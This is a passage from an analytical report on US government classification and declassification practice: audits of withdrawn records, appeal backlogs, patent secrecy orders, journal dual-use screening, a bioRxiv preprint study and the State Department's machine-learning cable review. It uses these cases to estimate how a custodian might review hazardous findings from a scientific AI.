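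If the cuts hardly overlapped, someone with both versions could read nearly the whole email. The reviewer had kept harmless text secret, released sensitive text, or done both. We can't tell from one email how often this happens. The National Security Archive has filed about 70,000 information requests and collects such cases under the title "Dubious Secrets", so it was well placed to find an extreme one.

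Starting in 1999, agencies reread records on the open shelves of the National Archives and withdrew those they thought earlier reviewers had released by mistake. After researchers complained, the Information Security Oversight Office counted at least 25,315 withdrawn records from ten re-reviews in a 2006 audit and examined 1,353 of them. It judged that 64% of the sample clearly met the standard for continued classification, 24% clearly should not have been withdrawn, and 12% were questionable. The results varied widely between re-reviews.

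| Re-review | Records withdrawn | Records sampled | Met the standard | Questionable | Clearly inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, series that a researcher's online documents came from | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

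The 24% figure includes all 134 FEMA records, which the auditors counted as inappropriate because the rules at the time banned reclassifying them, regardless of content. The audit also sampled small re-reviews much more heavily than the Air Force's large one. Weighting each row by the number of records withdrawn gives about 12% clearly inappropriate, 17% questionable and 71% that met the standard. So on this estimate, more than a quarter of the withdrawals were wrong or doubtful, even though the reviewers were looking for other people's mistakes.

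The 71% also points to the opposite error, since earlier reviewers had released records that still met the standard for secrecy. Reviewers made many of these releases in the first years of the 1995 order, before agencies had trained their staff. But the standard was so low that many records, some of them half a century old, met it only because a CIA official's name was on the distribution list.

Some reversals came from poor record keeping. After noticing that a researcher's collection of declassified documents had appeared online, the CIA reread the Archives series they came from and pulled 254 records, 28 of which it had apparently released itself in response to information requests. At the Kennedy Library, staff worried that they had released too much and picked out 405 documents for other agencies to check. The agencies ruled on 399 and cleared 319 of them (80%) for release in full. This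 is hard to reconcile with the auditors' 98% for the same library, unless the auditors used a looser test or sampled mostly records that were still closed.

The CIA also withdrew records that it knew were unclassified, because it feared that removing only the sensitive ones would show outsiders where to look. Mattsson and colleagues' games showed the same risk, that silence can give information away. A custodian who publishes nearly everything would also be tempted to withhold harmless findings as cover, because each gap in the output would hint at a hazard.

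The auditors sampled only records that somebody had released and somebody else had taken back, and these are likely to be harder to judge than most. The sample therefore can't represent classification across the government, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treats the audit as a snapshot of it. The audit is still good evidence that trained reviewers with written guides often reach different answers on borderline material.

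### From 1997 to 2026

The commission wanted Congress to write the basic rules into law, because any president could rewrite an executive order. Members of both parties introduced the Government Secrecy Act in May 1997. The bill, as amended by a Senate committee in June 1998, would have allowed classification only where the expected harm from disclosure outweighed the public interest in it, and would have required a written justification for every decision, including derivative ones. Relyea reported that July that both party leaders in the Senate supported the bill and that it was awaiting a vote. Congress never enacted it, and executive orders still govern the system.

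Another recommendation, a central office to coordinate declassification, took almost 13 years to carry out. President Obama created the National Declassification Center by executive order in December 2009. Blanton and Harper say the center still has to refer documents back to the agencies that produced them, which causes the delay it was supposed to prevent.

#### Counting secrets

Agencies reported 258,633 original classification decisions in 2005 and 53,425 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). The count fell to 39,240 in 2016, the lowest on record, though the Federation of American Scientists (2017) warned against reading much into the fall. Derivative decisions were far more numerous, totaling 52,778,354 in 2015, down 32% from the year before, according to the National Coalition for History.

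That last figure implies that agencies made about 25 million fewer derivative decisions in 2015 than in 2014. Some of the drop may be real, but agencies estimated these totals from samples, and the Information Security Oversight Office itself called the data "problematic". A State Department inspector general's report had also cast doubt on that department's count of original decisions. The increase from the 3.5 million reported for 1995 to the 52.8 million is therefore not reliable evidence that secrecy grew fifteenfold.

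The Information Security Oversight Office dropped its usual statistical summaries from its *2018 Report to the President*. Its director had analyzed the agencies' numbers and said he would look for more accurate measures. By then the government was creating petabytes of classified and other controlled data every month. The fiscal 2024 report gives the number of classifiers, staff and inspected documents, but no total for classification decisions. After more than 40 years of collecting statistics, the government can't say how many secrets it creates in a year or how many of them are unnecessary.

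The number of original classifiers has fallen by more than two-thirds since 1995, but that did not solve the problem either. Blanton and Harper argue that the volume of secrets rose anyway, because computers let one original decision be applied in any number of derivative ones. A custodian could likewise have few people writing hazard rules and still withhold a huge number of findings.

Inspections suggest that the copying remains careless. In fiscal 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. Most were marking errors, such as a missing list of sources, so the figure doesn't measure overclassification. But without a list of sources, a later reviewer can't easily tell why a document is secret. The office also checked nine classification guides and found fault with eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy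 or left too much of the decision to the user. Another agency had a good guide, but none of the employees interviewed had heard of it.

#### The people who review and the people who appeal

Agencies employed the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff on declassification in fiscal 2024. The largest group, 539, answered requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and another 97 handled a separate kind of request for declassification. Only about 480 worked on automatic, systematic and ad hoc review of old records. To match the roughly 87 million pages that agencies reviewed in such programs in 2015, each of those 480 people would need to review about 90 pages an hour all year.

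Those reviewers also have to handle far more electronic records. Blanton and Harper note that the first Bush White House left less than 100 gigabytes of them and the Trump White House left 250 terabytes. The National Archives' inflation-adjusted budget stayed roughly flat for 30 years. One presidential library estimated that it would need 12 years to complete a request for records of a single meeting.

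The US government has spent much more on keeping secrets than on declassifying them. The Information Security Oversight Office estimated that the government spent $18.39 billion on classification in fiscal 2017. That is nearly 14 times what agencies outside the intelligence community reported spending on declassification in total from 1997 to 2007, without adjusting for inflation.

Appeals have fared worst. People whose requests an agency refuses can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which has officials from several departments. The panel had 221 appeals waiting in fiscal 2010 and 1,286 in fiscal 2019, while the number it decided fell from 49 a year to 24, according to ISCAP (2019). In fiscal 2024 it decided 14, and about 1,200 were pending. It closed another 44 because they were invalid or the requester had withdrawn. Even counting those closures, an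 appeal filed at the end of the year would wait about 20 years at that rate if the panel took cases in order.

The 14 decisions covered 436 pages. Agencies reported the equivalent of 23 full-time staff working on the panel's declassifications, or 19 decided pages per person for the year. Some of that work must have gone into cases that are still open, but a contested decision clearly takes far more work than a routine one.

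The panel has ruled for declassification more than 75% of the time since 1996. Blanton and Harper take this as a measure of overclassification, but the figure covers only appealed documents. People are unlikely to spend years appealing when they expect to lose, so the overclassified share of all secrets could be much lower. Agencies should at least have learned from the decisions, but Blanton and Harper report that agencies did not add the results to their guides, and the same disputes kept coming back.

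The latest official assessment is the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (May 28, 2026). Congress created the board in 2000 to advise on releasing records of public interest. In 2025 the board focused on overclassification and the lack of common standards. It also heard from agencies that are testing AI for declassification, as the State Department has already done with diplomatic cables. The board also asked for stable funding.

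The board gives priority to two sets of records from the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001: a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reporting from the three years before the attacks, and 17 interview transcripts. Both remain classified, against the commission's stated wishes. An official could read the summary in under an hour, so a shortage of reading time can't explain why it has stayed secret for more than two decades. More or faster reviewers would not have made it public unless someone with authority was willing to approve its release.

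### From old records to new findings

A custodian's reviewers would have stronger reasons for caution than most government classifiers do. Releasing a recipe for a toxin could kill people, and the reviewer's name might be on the decision. If the reviewer withheld a harmless paper, hardly anyone would notice. Researchers can complain when their work is withheld, but a scientific AI could produce many findings with no human author. As with records in an archive, people couldn't ask for findings they had never heard of.

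However, the government's overclassification rates shouldn't be used as forecasts for scientific AI, because some government secrecy protects officials rather than the country. Blanton and Harper cite Erwin Griswold, who argued for the government in the Pentagon Papers case and later said that most classification covered up embarrassment. A company running a scientific AI would have different motives for secrecy, such as keeping a discovery from competitors.

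The largest difference from reviewing scientific findings is that most political and military secrets lose their sensitivity with time, as plans are carried out, governments change and the people involved die. Steven Garfinkel, who ran the oversight office, said in 1996 that when reviewers looked at material at least 40 years old, they declassified "far more than 99 percent of it". An archive that falls decades behind therefore does little harm to security when it finally releases its records, although historians have to do without them until then. But the Moynihan Commission thought that information that would help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons would always need protection. The most worrying scientific findings belong in that group. A reviewer can't expect a method for making a pathogen more transmissible to become safe with time, and has to judge it without the hindsight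 that makes old records easier to assess.

Some findings become harmless quickly, as the HAWK attack did once the designers withdrew the scheme. But a finding can also lose value while it waits for review. Although a historian can still use a 1961 memo when it is released decades later, a treatment that waits 25 years for review is no use to the patients who needed it in the meantime.

The government can also keep its old records secret for as long as it controls the copies, because nobody will independently discover the minutes of a 1961 meeting. But scientists elsewhere, or another AI, can rediscover a fact about nature.

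## How rare are hazardous findings, and do expert reviewers agree on them?

The earlier examples assumed that 1 finding in 1,000 is hazardous. Journals, the US patent system and one study of preprints provide figures to compare with that guess. These figures cover work that somebody flagged or withheld, which isn't quite the same as work that was hazardous. An editor may publish a hazardous paper because its benefits seem to outweigh its risks, or because there is no practical way to withhold it.

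### Journals

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) publishes 16 journals, including the *Journal of Virology*. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how ASM screens manuscripts. Software searches each one for worrying words and phrases, including the names of agents on the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. People also answer questions about how someone could misuse the work. According to *Science Editor*, the referee form has also asked about misuse since 2007, and a ticked box alerts the editor. A flagged manuscript goes to the journal's editor in chief and sometimes on to a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

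By February 2023 the society had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, although it had published some with an accompanying editorial. That record is more informative the more manuscripts it covers. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* reports that the society ran a separate check for faulty images on 2,627 accepted manuscripts in the year from March 2023. If it accepted that many every year from 2007 to 2022, the total would be about 42,000.

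When something has never happened in n cases, statisticians often take 3/n as a rough upper limit on its true rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. Here the limit is 3/42,000, or 1 in 14,000, and it would be lower if it included the submissions that the journals rejected for other reasons. The society was willing to stop papers on other grounds. The image check raised concerns about 410 of the 2,627 manuscripts and led one journal to revoke an acceptance during the first month.

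Other journals have checked for hazards less carefully. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey by Resnik and colleagues of 400 life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Only 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. The true number was probably higher than nine, because one editor had handled manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term.

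Even the best-known controversies ended in publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists papers on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, on H5N1 and H7N1 bird flu, and on the synthesis of horsepox virus. In each case, editors, journal committees or outside advisers eventually decided in favor of publishing.

A partial exception came in 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralize. They flagged the danger themselves, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them withhold the sequence, which it normally requires authors to publish. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* that they knew of no earlier life sciences paper redacted for security reasons. Government scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did neutralize the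 toxin, so the redacted sequence was less dangerous than the researchers had feared.

Editors also had few ways to withhold anything. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the US government either classifies fundamental research or leaves it free to be published. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* points out that classifying a paper is impractical when the work took place in an ordinary laboratory, and that redaction isn't an option unless export controls apply. Editors therefore almost always published papers in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety precautions. The limit of 1 in 14,000 describes how often editors withheld papers under those conditions, and the share of papers that were hazardous could be higher.

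### Patents and weapons laboratories

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can impose a secrecy order on a patent application if it believes that publication would be "detrimental to national security". The inventor then gets no patent and may not reveal the invention until the government lifts the order.

In fiscal 2024, the government imposed 356 new secrecy orders and the patent office received about 466,000 new applications. That is roughly one order for every 1,300 applications, close to the guess of 1 in 1,000. The application total is estimated from USPTO (2026), which gives about 475,233 for fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before. The counts below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* and don't include applications that agencies examined and then let through.

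| Fiscal year | New orders | Of these, on private inventors | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

New patent secrecy orders rose almost eightfold, from 45 in 2020 to 356 in 2024. At the 2024 volume of applications, 45 orders would be about 1 in 10,000. Inventions are very unlikely to have become eight times as dangerous in four years, so most of the rise probably reflects changes in what contractors filed and what agencies asked the patent office to keep secret. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of the 2024 orders. Of all 356 orders that year, 145 were of a type meant for export control and 94 covered classified material.

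Most secrecy orders apply to inventions that the government helped to develop (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). A civilian scientific AI is more like a private inventor who works without government money. Such inventors received 29 orders in 2021, the most in these five years, and none in 2024. The 2021 figure is about 1 order for every 16,000 applications at the 2024 volume. Agencies may also issue fewer orders to private inventors for legal reasons, because these orders restrain speech before publication and, in the view of the Federation of American Scientists (2013), may be especially open to a First Amendment challenge.

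Patent secrecy orders expire after a year, but the Federation of American Scientists (2017) found that the government renews most of them each year. In 2024 it rescinded 40 of the 6,155 orders in force at the start of the year. At that pace it would need about 150 years to lift them all. The total had risen to 6,543 in fiscal 2025, with 18 new orders on private inventors, according to the video *Your patent sucks*.

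The US nuclear weapons laboratories review their scientists' papers before publication. At Los Alamos, reviewers compare each paper or talk with the classification rules, and a cleared paper gets a number that starts with LA-UR, for "Los Alamos Unlimited Release". The share of papers that fail such a review would be a poor guide to how often weapons research is hazardous, because the scientists know the rules and leave out much of the secret material as they write.

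### What a language model flagged on bioRxiv

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. Preprints are papers posted online before peer review, and bioRxiv is the main server for them in biology.

Software first searched for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms. These terms came from 2024 US rules and the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 in 17 categories. Nine categories covered dual-use research, three covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five covered how much operational detail the text revealed. A score of 3 meant clear indirect or partial direct evidence of a concern.

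The model scored every abstract three times, with the categories in a different order each time. An abstract counted as flagged if its average score in any category was at least 3.

| Stage | Preprints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 52,713 | |
| Matched a keyword | 2,361 | 4.5% of the full set |
| Scored by GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 42% of the matches |
| Flagged in any category | 232 | 23.2% of those scored |
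| Flagged for dual-use concerns | 114 | 11.4% of those scored |
| Flagged for pandemic potential | 142 | 14.2% of those scored |
| Flagged for operational detail | 53 | 5.3% of those scored |
| Flagged in all three groups | 13 | 1.3% of those scored |

If GPT-4.1 had flagged the remaining matches at the same rate, it would have flagged about 550 preprints, or 1% of the full set. Counting only those flagged in all three groups gives about 31, or 1 in 1,700, so the estimate varies by a factor of 18 depending on how strict the definition is. The set included only papers that were already public, so it left out any that were withheld or that bioRxiv's staff had turned away.

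Human experts did not then check the scores on a large scale. Sharma and colleagues call the scores an algorithmic consensus and say they aren't arguing that the flagged papers are dangerous. A study meant to prepare for an outbreak can easily score 3, since it has to discuss how a pathogen behaves. The 1% is best read as the share of biology preprints that touch on a hazardous subject.

An abstract gives a paper's subject and main result. The details needed to repeat the work are usually in the methods section, supplementary files or code, which the model was not given. It could therefore flag a paper that contains nothing useful to an attacker, or miss a dangerous supplement because the abstract is bland.

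The study compared papers that had matched a keyword with two control groups. The matched papers averaged 1.16 across the 17 categories, 500 biology preprints that had matched no keyword averaged 0.02, and 500 preprints from a server outside biology averaged 0.001. The model can evidently tell one subject from another, but averages are a poor guide to rare cases. The keyword filter removed 50,352 preprints. Even if experts had read all 500 biology controls and found nothing hazardous, the rate among the removed papers could still be as high as 0.6% by the 3/n rule, or about 300 papers. Sharma and colleagues also show that the model's scores differ from random ones, but so would the scores of a model that gave every paper a zero.

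The scores depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave the same keyword matches an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average. With the same cutoff of 3, it would presumably have flagged far fewer papers.

GPT-4.1's ratings also varied between runs. Sharma and colleagues measured the consistency of its three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before they rely on such ratings, and no category reached it. Eight of the 17 categories reached 0.67, the minimum for tentative conclusions, counting one that was rounded up. The two lowest, at 0.33 and 0.40, were both among the five on operational detail, which would matter most to a hazard reviewer because they come closest to measuring whether a text would help somebody do harm. The paper also labels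 several of the dual-use categories inconsistently, so the results for single categories need some caution.

### Do experts agree?

Agreement between runs of one model doesn't show that the model is right, so the obvious remedy is to ask experts. The best-known test of expert agreement is the NSABB's review of two papers on H5N1 bird flu, one by Ron Fouchier's group and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's. In December 2011, the board unanimously recommended publishing both only in edited form. On March 30, 2012, it reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

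The board had reasons to change its mind. Both groups had revised and clarified their manuscripts, and the members had heard more about the risks and benefits, including some information that wasn't public. The partial release they had first wanted was also hard to arrange under the 1985 directive. The reversal shows that a hazard decision can depend heavily on how clearly the authors write and what the reviewers know at the time. It doesn't prove that the members were careless in December.

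The 12 to 6 vote gives a rough measure of agreement. Eighteen voters form 153 possible pairs. Both members voted for publication in 66 of those pairs and against it in 15. If a custodian had sent Fouchier's paper to two of these members at random, the chance of them agreeing would have been 81 in 153, or 53%. That is barely above the 50% expected from coin flips, even though these members had spent months on the case and discussed it together. If the custodian had sent it to only one of them, the chance of getting a no would have been one in three.

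This was an unusually hard paper, and experts would agree far more often on ordinary ones. But a high overall rate of agreement can hide disagreement where it matters. If 1 finding in 1,000 were borderline, two reviewers who agreed on every plainly harmless finding and only half of the borderline ones would agree 99.95% of the time, yet neither's judgment would help the other with the difficult cases. A useful study would have several experts independently rate the same set of findings, including many borderline ones. Government reviewers of old records also disagree about borderline material.

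Part of the trouble is the definition of "dual use research of concern", which Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, argued had failed to clearly mark out research that needs extra scrutiny. Reviewers have also had little chance to learn from each other. In 2005, three large British research funders began reviewing grant applications for potential misuse, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that little was made public about how these assessments worked in practice. And nobody can check a reviewer's answer afterward the way a cryptographer can run the HAWK attack, because a paper that was withheld and never misused might have been harmless.

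### The US rules in late 2026

The rules on dangerous biological research changed in 2026, and they now leave more to expert judgment. According to GAO, the congressional watchdog, an executive order of May 2025 called for stronger oversight, and NIH suspended funding for the affected projects that June. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, replaces the 2024 policy from which the bioRxiv study took part of its keyword list.

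The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Work with a biological agent falls under this term if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful and recreating an extinct one. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research that involves countries or institutions of concern.

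Before applying for federal money, scientists must state in writing whether their project meets or might meet the definition. If so, they and a panel of at least five experts at their institution analyze the risks and benefits. A single national review body then examines the project and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable. Urgent cases should take no more than 30 days. If a project unexpectedly turns out to meet the definition, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

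The older policy relied more on lists of agents, which are easy to apply but miss whatever isn't on them. The new one depends on whether people with relevant expertise would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Two careful experts could easily disagree about what meets that standard. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules.

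The rules are also only partly in force. The policy set deadlines of October 18 to create the national review body, November 17 for agencies to issue guidance to institutions, and January 16, 2027 for institutions to set up their panels. As of September 2026, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, NIH was still pausing all potentially dangerous gain-of-function work until it settled its own requirements. A separate NIH draft (2026) would extend the agency's laboratory safety rules to all biohazards while removing needless administrative requirements for low-risk research. The comment period ended on October 19.

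The policy's most important provision for a scientific AI exempts purely computational research from prohibition, even research that designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make such an agent with federal money. It only suggests that journals consider extra review for risky manuscripts. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but doesn't call for a ban on using it in hazardous biology, and that the White House science office will convene a group to follow developments. A custodian of a scientific AI could therefore comply with the policy and still have to decide alone whether to publish a hazardous design.

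The policy could at least improve the evidence on base rates. Each year the national review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the statements in which scientists said their projects raised no concern. Neither the patent counts nor the bioRxiv study includes a comparable expert check of work that the first screen cleared. The body must also publish an annual report on its recommendations.

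### Would an AI's findings be hazardous as rarely?

The human figures describe what people chose to study and then tried to publish. A biologist who has a dangerous idea may drop it because it seems wrong, no funder would pay for it, or the experiment would put them at risk. Most of the screening happens before a manuscript reaches a journal. A scientific AI may answer a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one, and the person asking doesn't need a laboratory or a funder.

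The base rate for an AI would therefore depend mostly on who uses it and what they ask. Suppose it produces 52,000 findings a year for ordinary researchers, of which about five (1 in 10,000) are hazardous. If one more user spends a few weeks asking for dangerous designs and gets 500, the base rate rises about a hundredfold, to about 1%. A well-meaning user could have a similar effect by asking for predictions about every variant of a toxin while developing an antidote. People also rephrase a question when a system refuses to answer it, whereas few scientists would repeat a year of experiments to get past an editor.

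The base rate of hazardous findings could also be lower than in human work. If the same AI added 380,000 crystal structures to its output, nearly all of them harmless, the base rate would fall sharply while the number of hazardous findings stayed about the same. A custodian may therefore report a very low base rate only because the system produces many trivial results.

A custodian would have to measure the rate on the system's own findings, which takes a lot of reviewing when hazards are rare. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1 finding in 10,000 is hazardous, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen findings and find no hazards. The team of 20 from the earlier example reads 200 findings a week, so this would take 150 weeks, during which the team could review nothing else. By then the AI would have produced 150,000 findings, and its users might be asking for quite different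 things.

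## How well has automated review worked where it has been tried?

In 1997 the Moynihan Commission found that several US agencies had built, or were building, programs that estimated how much damage a disclosure would do and then made the classification decision for the official. The commission thought even the most advanced programs could not remove the subjectivity from classification, since somebody still has to judge what counts as serious damage.

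It expected much more from "decision tools", which guide a person through each step but leave the decision to them. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, was developing one that let an author classify a document only after working through the criteria and certifying that the contents met them. At the National Security Council, staff could not send or print an internal email until they had stated whether it needed classification. A former official thought this had helped reduce how much the council classified.

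Decision tools make people slow down and think, which helps in an office that classifies by habit. But a custodian who receives 1,000 findings a week needs to decide faster. The State Department had the same need, and in 2022 it tried using a model to decide the easy cases without human review.

### The State Department's cables

Diplomatic cables are formal messages between Washington and its embassies. Secret ones become public after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to exempt them. Reviewers used to open each cable on a screen and click to declassify it or keep it secret. Eric Stein, the official in charge, said they typically released 98% to 99% of what they read (Office of Government Information Services, *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2023). They were reviewing more than 100,000 cables a year. Jeffery Charlston, head of the division that does this work, wrote in *Perspectives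 on History* (2023) that the number would pass 650,000 by 2030.

Between October 2022 and January 2023, five data scientists trained a model on decisions that reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model scores each new cable from 0 to 1, with higher scores for cables that resemble those reviewers withheld. The team had the model clear cables scoring below 0.01, mark those above 0.90 to stay secret, and leave the rest for a person to read.

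The team tested the model on 78,023 cables from 1997, which reviewers had also read. The table uses counts from the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023). The approximate figures are calculated from its statement that 3.47% of the cables were exempt from release.

| Model's answer | Cables | Reviewers released | Reviewers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
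| Release | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| Undecided | 28,433 | about 26,800 | about 1,640 |
| Withhold | 883 | 164 | 719 |
| Total | 78,023 | about 75,300 | about 2,700 |

Charlston wrote that the model was correct on 99.29% of its decisions to release cables and 81.43% of its decisions to withhold them. This means that reviewers had also released 48,361 of the 48,707 cables the model cleared and withheld 719 of the 883 it marked to stay secret.

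Neither percentage is the model's sensitivity. Of the roughly 2,700 cables that reviewers had withheld, the model flagged 27%, left 61% for a person and cleared 13%. If the department had released everything the model cleared, about one in eight of the withheld cables would have become public. The 99.29% is so high largely because nearly all the cables were harmless.

The department's slides compare the model's overall accuracy of 98.97% with the 96.53% that a program would score by releasing every cable. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the first figure leaves out the undecided cables and the second includes them. On the 49,590 cables that the model decided, releasing everything would have been right 97.85% of the time, so the model cut the errors by about half.

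A stronger argument for the model is that someone who read only the cables it withheld or left undecided would have found 87% of all the sensitive cables while reading 38% of the total.

### The first live review

In 2023 the department used the model on 121,536 cables from 1998. Charlston reports that this took 20 minutes of computing, compared with a year of staff work. The model cleared 72,891 cables, marked 1,427 to stay secret and left 47,218 undecided. If the 1997 error rates had held and nobody had checked the results, the department would have wrongly released about 518 cables (0.71% of those cleared) and wrongly kept about 265 secret (18.57% of those withheld).

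Reviewers checked the model's decisions in two rounds. After the first round, the team retrained the model and ran it again, and the share of cables it left undecided fell from 39% to 8% (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024, *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*). The table compares the agreement the team expected from its tests with the agreement the reviewers found.

| Check | Cables checked | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
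|---|---|---|---|
| First round, cleared by the model | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| First round, withheld by the model | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Second round, cleared by the model | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Second round, withheld by the model | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

People decided whether to release 20% of the cables, including every one that stayed secret. The department released the other 80%, about 97,000 cables, without human review, apart from the random checks. If the second-round rate applied to all of them, reviewers would have withheld about 490. The department estimated the accuracy at 99%, plus or minus one percentage point, so the number could be as high as 1,900.

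Charlston describes the reviewers as "confirming" the model's results. If they could see its answer before giving their own, they may have agreed with it more often than they would have otherwise. A custodian could avoid this by mixing the model's clearances with other findings and hiding its answers from the checkers.

Stehle and colleagues traced the 58.1% to reviewers misreading the declassification guidance, though it looks like a failure of the model. They resolved the problem by going over the policy with the reviewers. They could easily have missed the cause and retrained the model on the reviewers' mistaken answers.

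### What counts as a right answer

In all of these figures, an answer is "right" if it matches a State Department reviewer's. Stein told the advisory committee that the team had assumed the reviews of the 1995 and 1996 cables "were perfect", and he acknowledged that this was a risk.

The risk is greater for consistent mistakes than for occasional ones. If a tired reviewer sometimes withholds a harmless cable, the effect on a model trained on many thousands of decisions should be small. But if reviewers always withheld cables that mentioned a certain kind of meeting, whether or not the contents were sensitive, the model would learn to do the same. A test that compared the model's decisions with those reviewers' decisions would count this overclassification as correct. A better test would have people from outside the department judge a random sample of cables without seeing either set of decisions.

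Building the model exposed some of the reviewers' bad habits. Stein said the data scientists kept asking why reviewers did things a particular way, and that sometimes the only answer was that they always had. Charlston also wrote that the software was drawing attention to human inconsistencies and errors.

The model screens only for the State Department's own reasons to keep a cable secret. It handled information from other agencies poorly, and reviewers still have to refer cables containing it to those agencies. It also needs regular retraining, because new subjects appear in the cables every year and an old subject can suddenly become sensitive again. Before the live review, staff read a sample of 1998 cables by hand so that the team could update the model.

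Other kinds of record will be harder to review than cables, which have had much the same format for decades. Stein expected the model to start failing on emails with two or three different types of attachment. The department's classified emails had reached 12 million a year by 2018. A scientific AI's findings might include a proof, a protein design and a table of predictions, so reviewing them would be more like reviewing emails than cables.

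### Can the savings keep up?

By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number people had to read by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). When the department released the first of these cables to the public, Federal News Network reported that the model was 97% as accurate as humans. That figure is not very informative by itself, since a program that released every 1997 cable would have agreed with the reviewers almost as often.

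The most recent account is Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* (May 2026), in which the department's Timothy Kootz says that its AI tools review records for declassification "faster and more consistently than a human team". He was speaking on a panel sponsored by Casepoint, a company that sells software for this kind of work, and the article gives no error rates. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the tools are accurate, because a program can make the same mistake every time.

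Growth in the number of cables could cancel out even an 80% saving within a few years. If people still had to read 20% of the cables in 2030, that would be at least 130,000 cables, more than the department's entire load for 1998. Kootz expects the cable workload to grow fivefold and says the department can't keep up without AI.

With the same reduction in human reading, people at the custodian in the earlier example would have to read 200 of the 1,000 findings a week, which is exactly what the team of 20 can manage. The backlog would no longer grow by 800 a week, but the team would still fall behind in busy weeks because it would have no spare capacity.

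Such a model would be hard to build. The State Department trained and tested its model on more than 300,000 cables that reviewers had already made decisions about in their normal work. Twenty reviewers reading a total of 200 findings a week would need almost 29 years to make that many decisions. If 1 finding in 1,000 were hazardous, those decisions would include only about 300 hazardous examples, spread over every field from virology to cryptography. Journals can't supply more, because they have almost never withheld anything.

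### Looking for nuclear secrets

The Energy Department's search for nuclear secrets is closer to hazard review. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Officials call this information Restricted Data, and it is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding that it should be. The Moynihan Commission noted that people therefore call it "born classified".

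Under the legal definition, a reviewer decides whether a document contains the kind of information the law describes, instead of estimating how much damage it could do. That is simpler for the reviewer and should be easier to do with software too. But the definition doesn't account for what outsiders already know. Scientists and other critics complained to officials of the commission's time that the system didn't account for changes in technology or the large amount of nuclear information already public. A program that applied the definition perfectly would withhold too much for the same reason.

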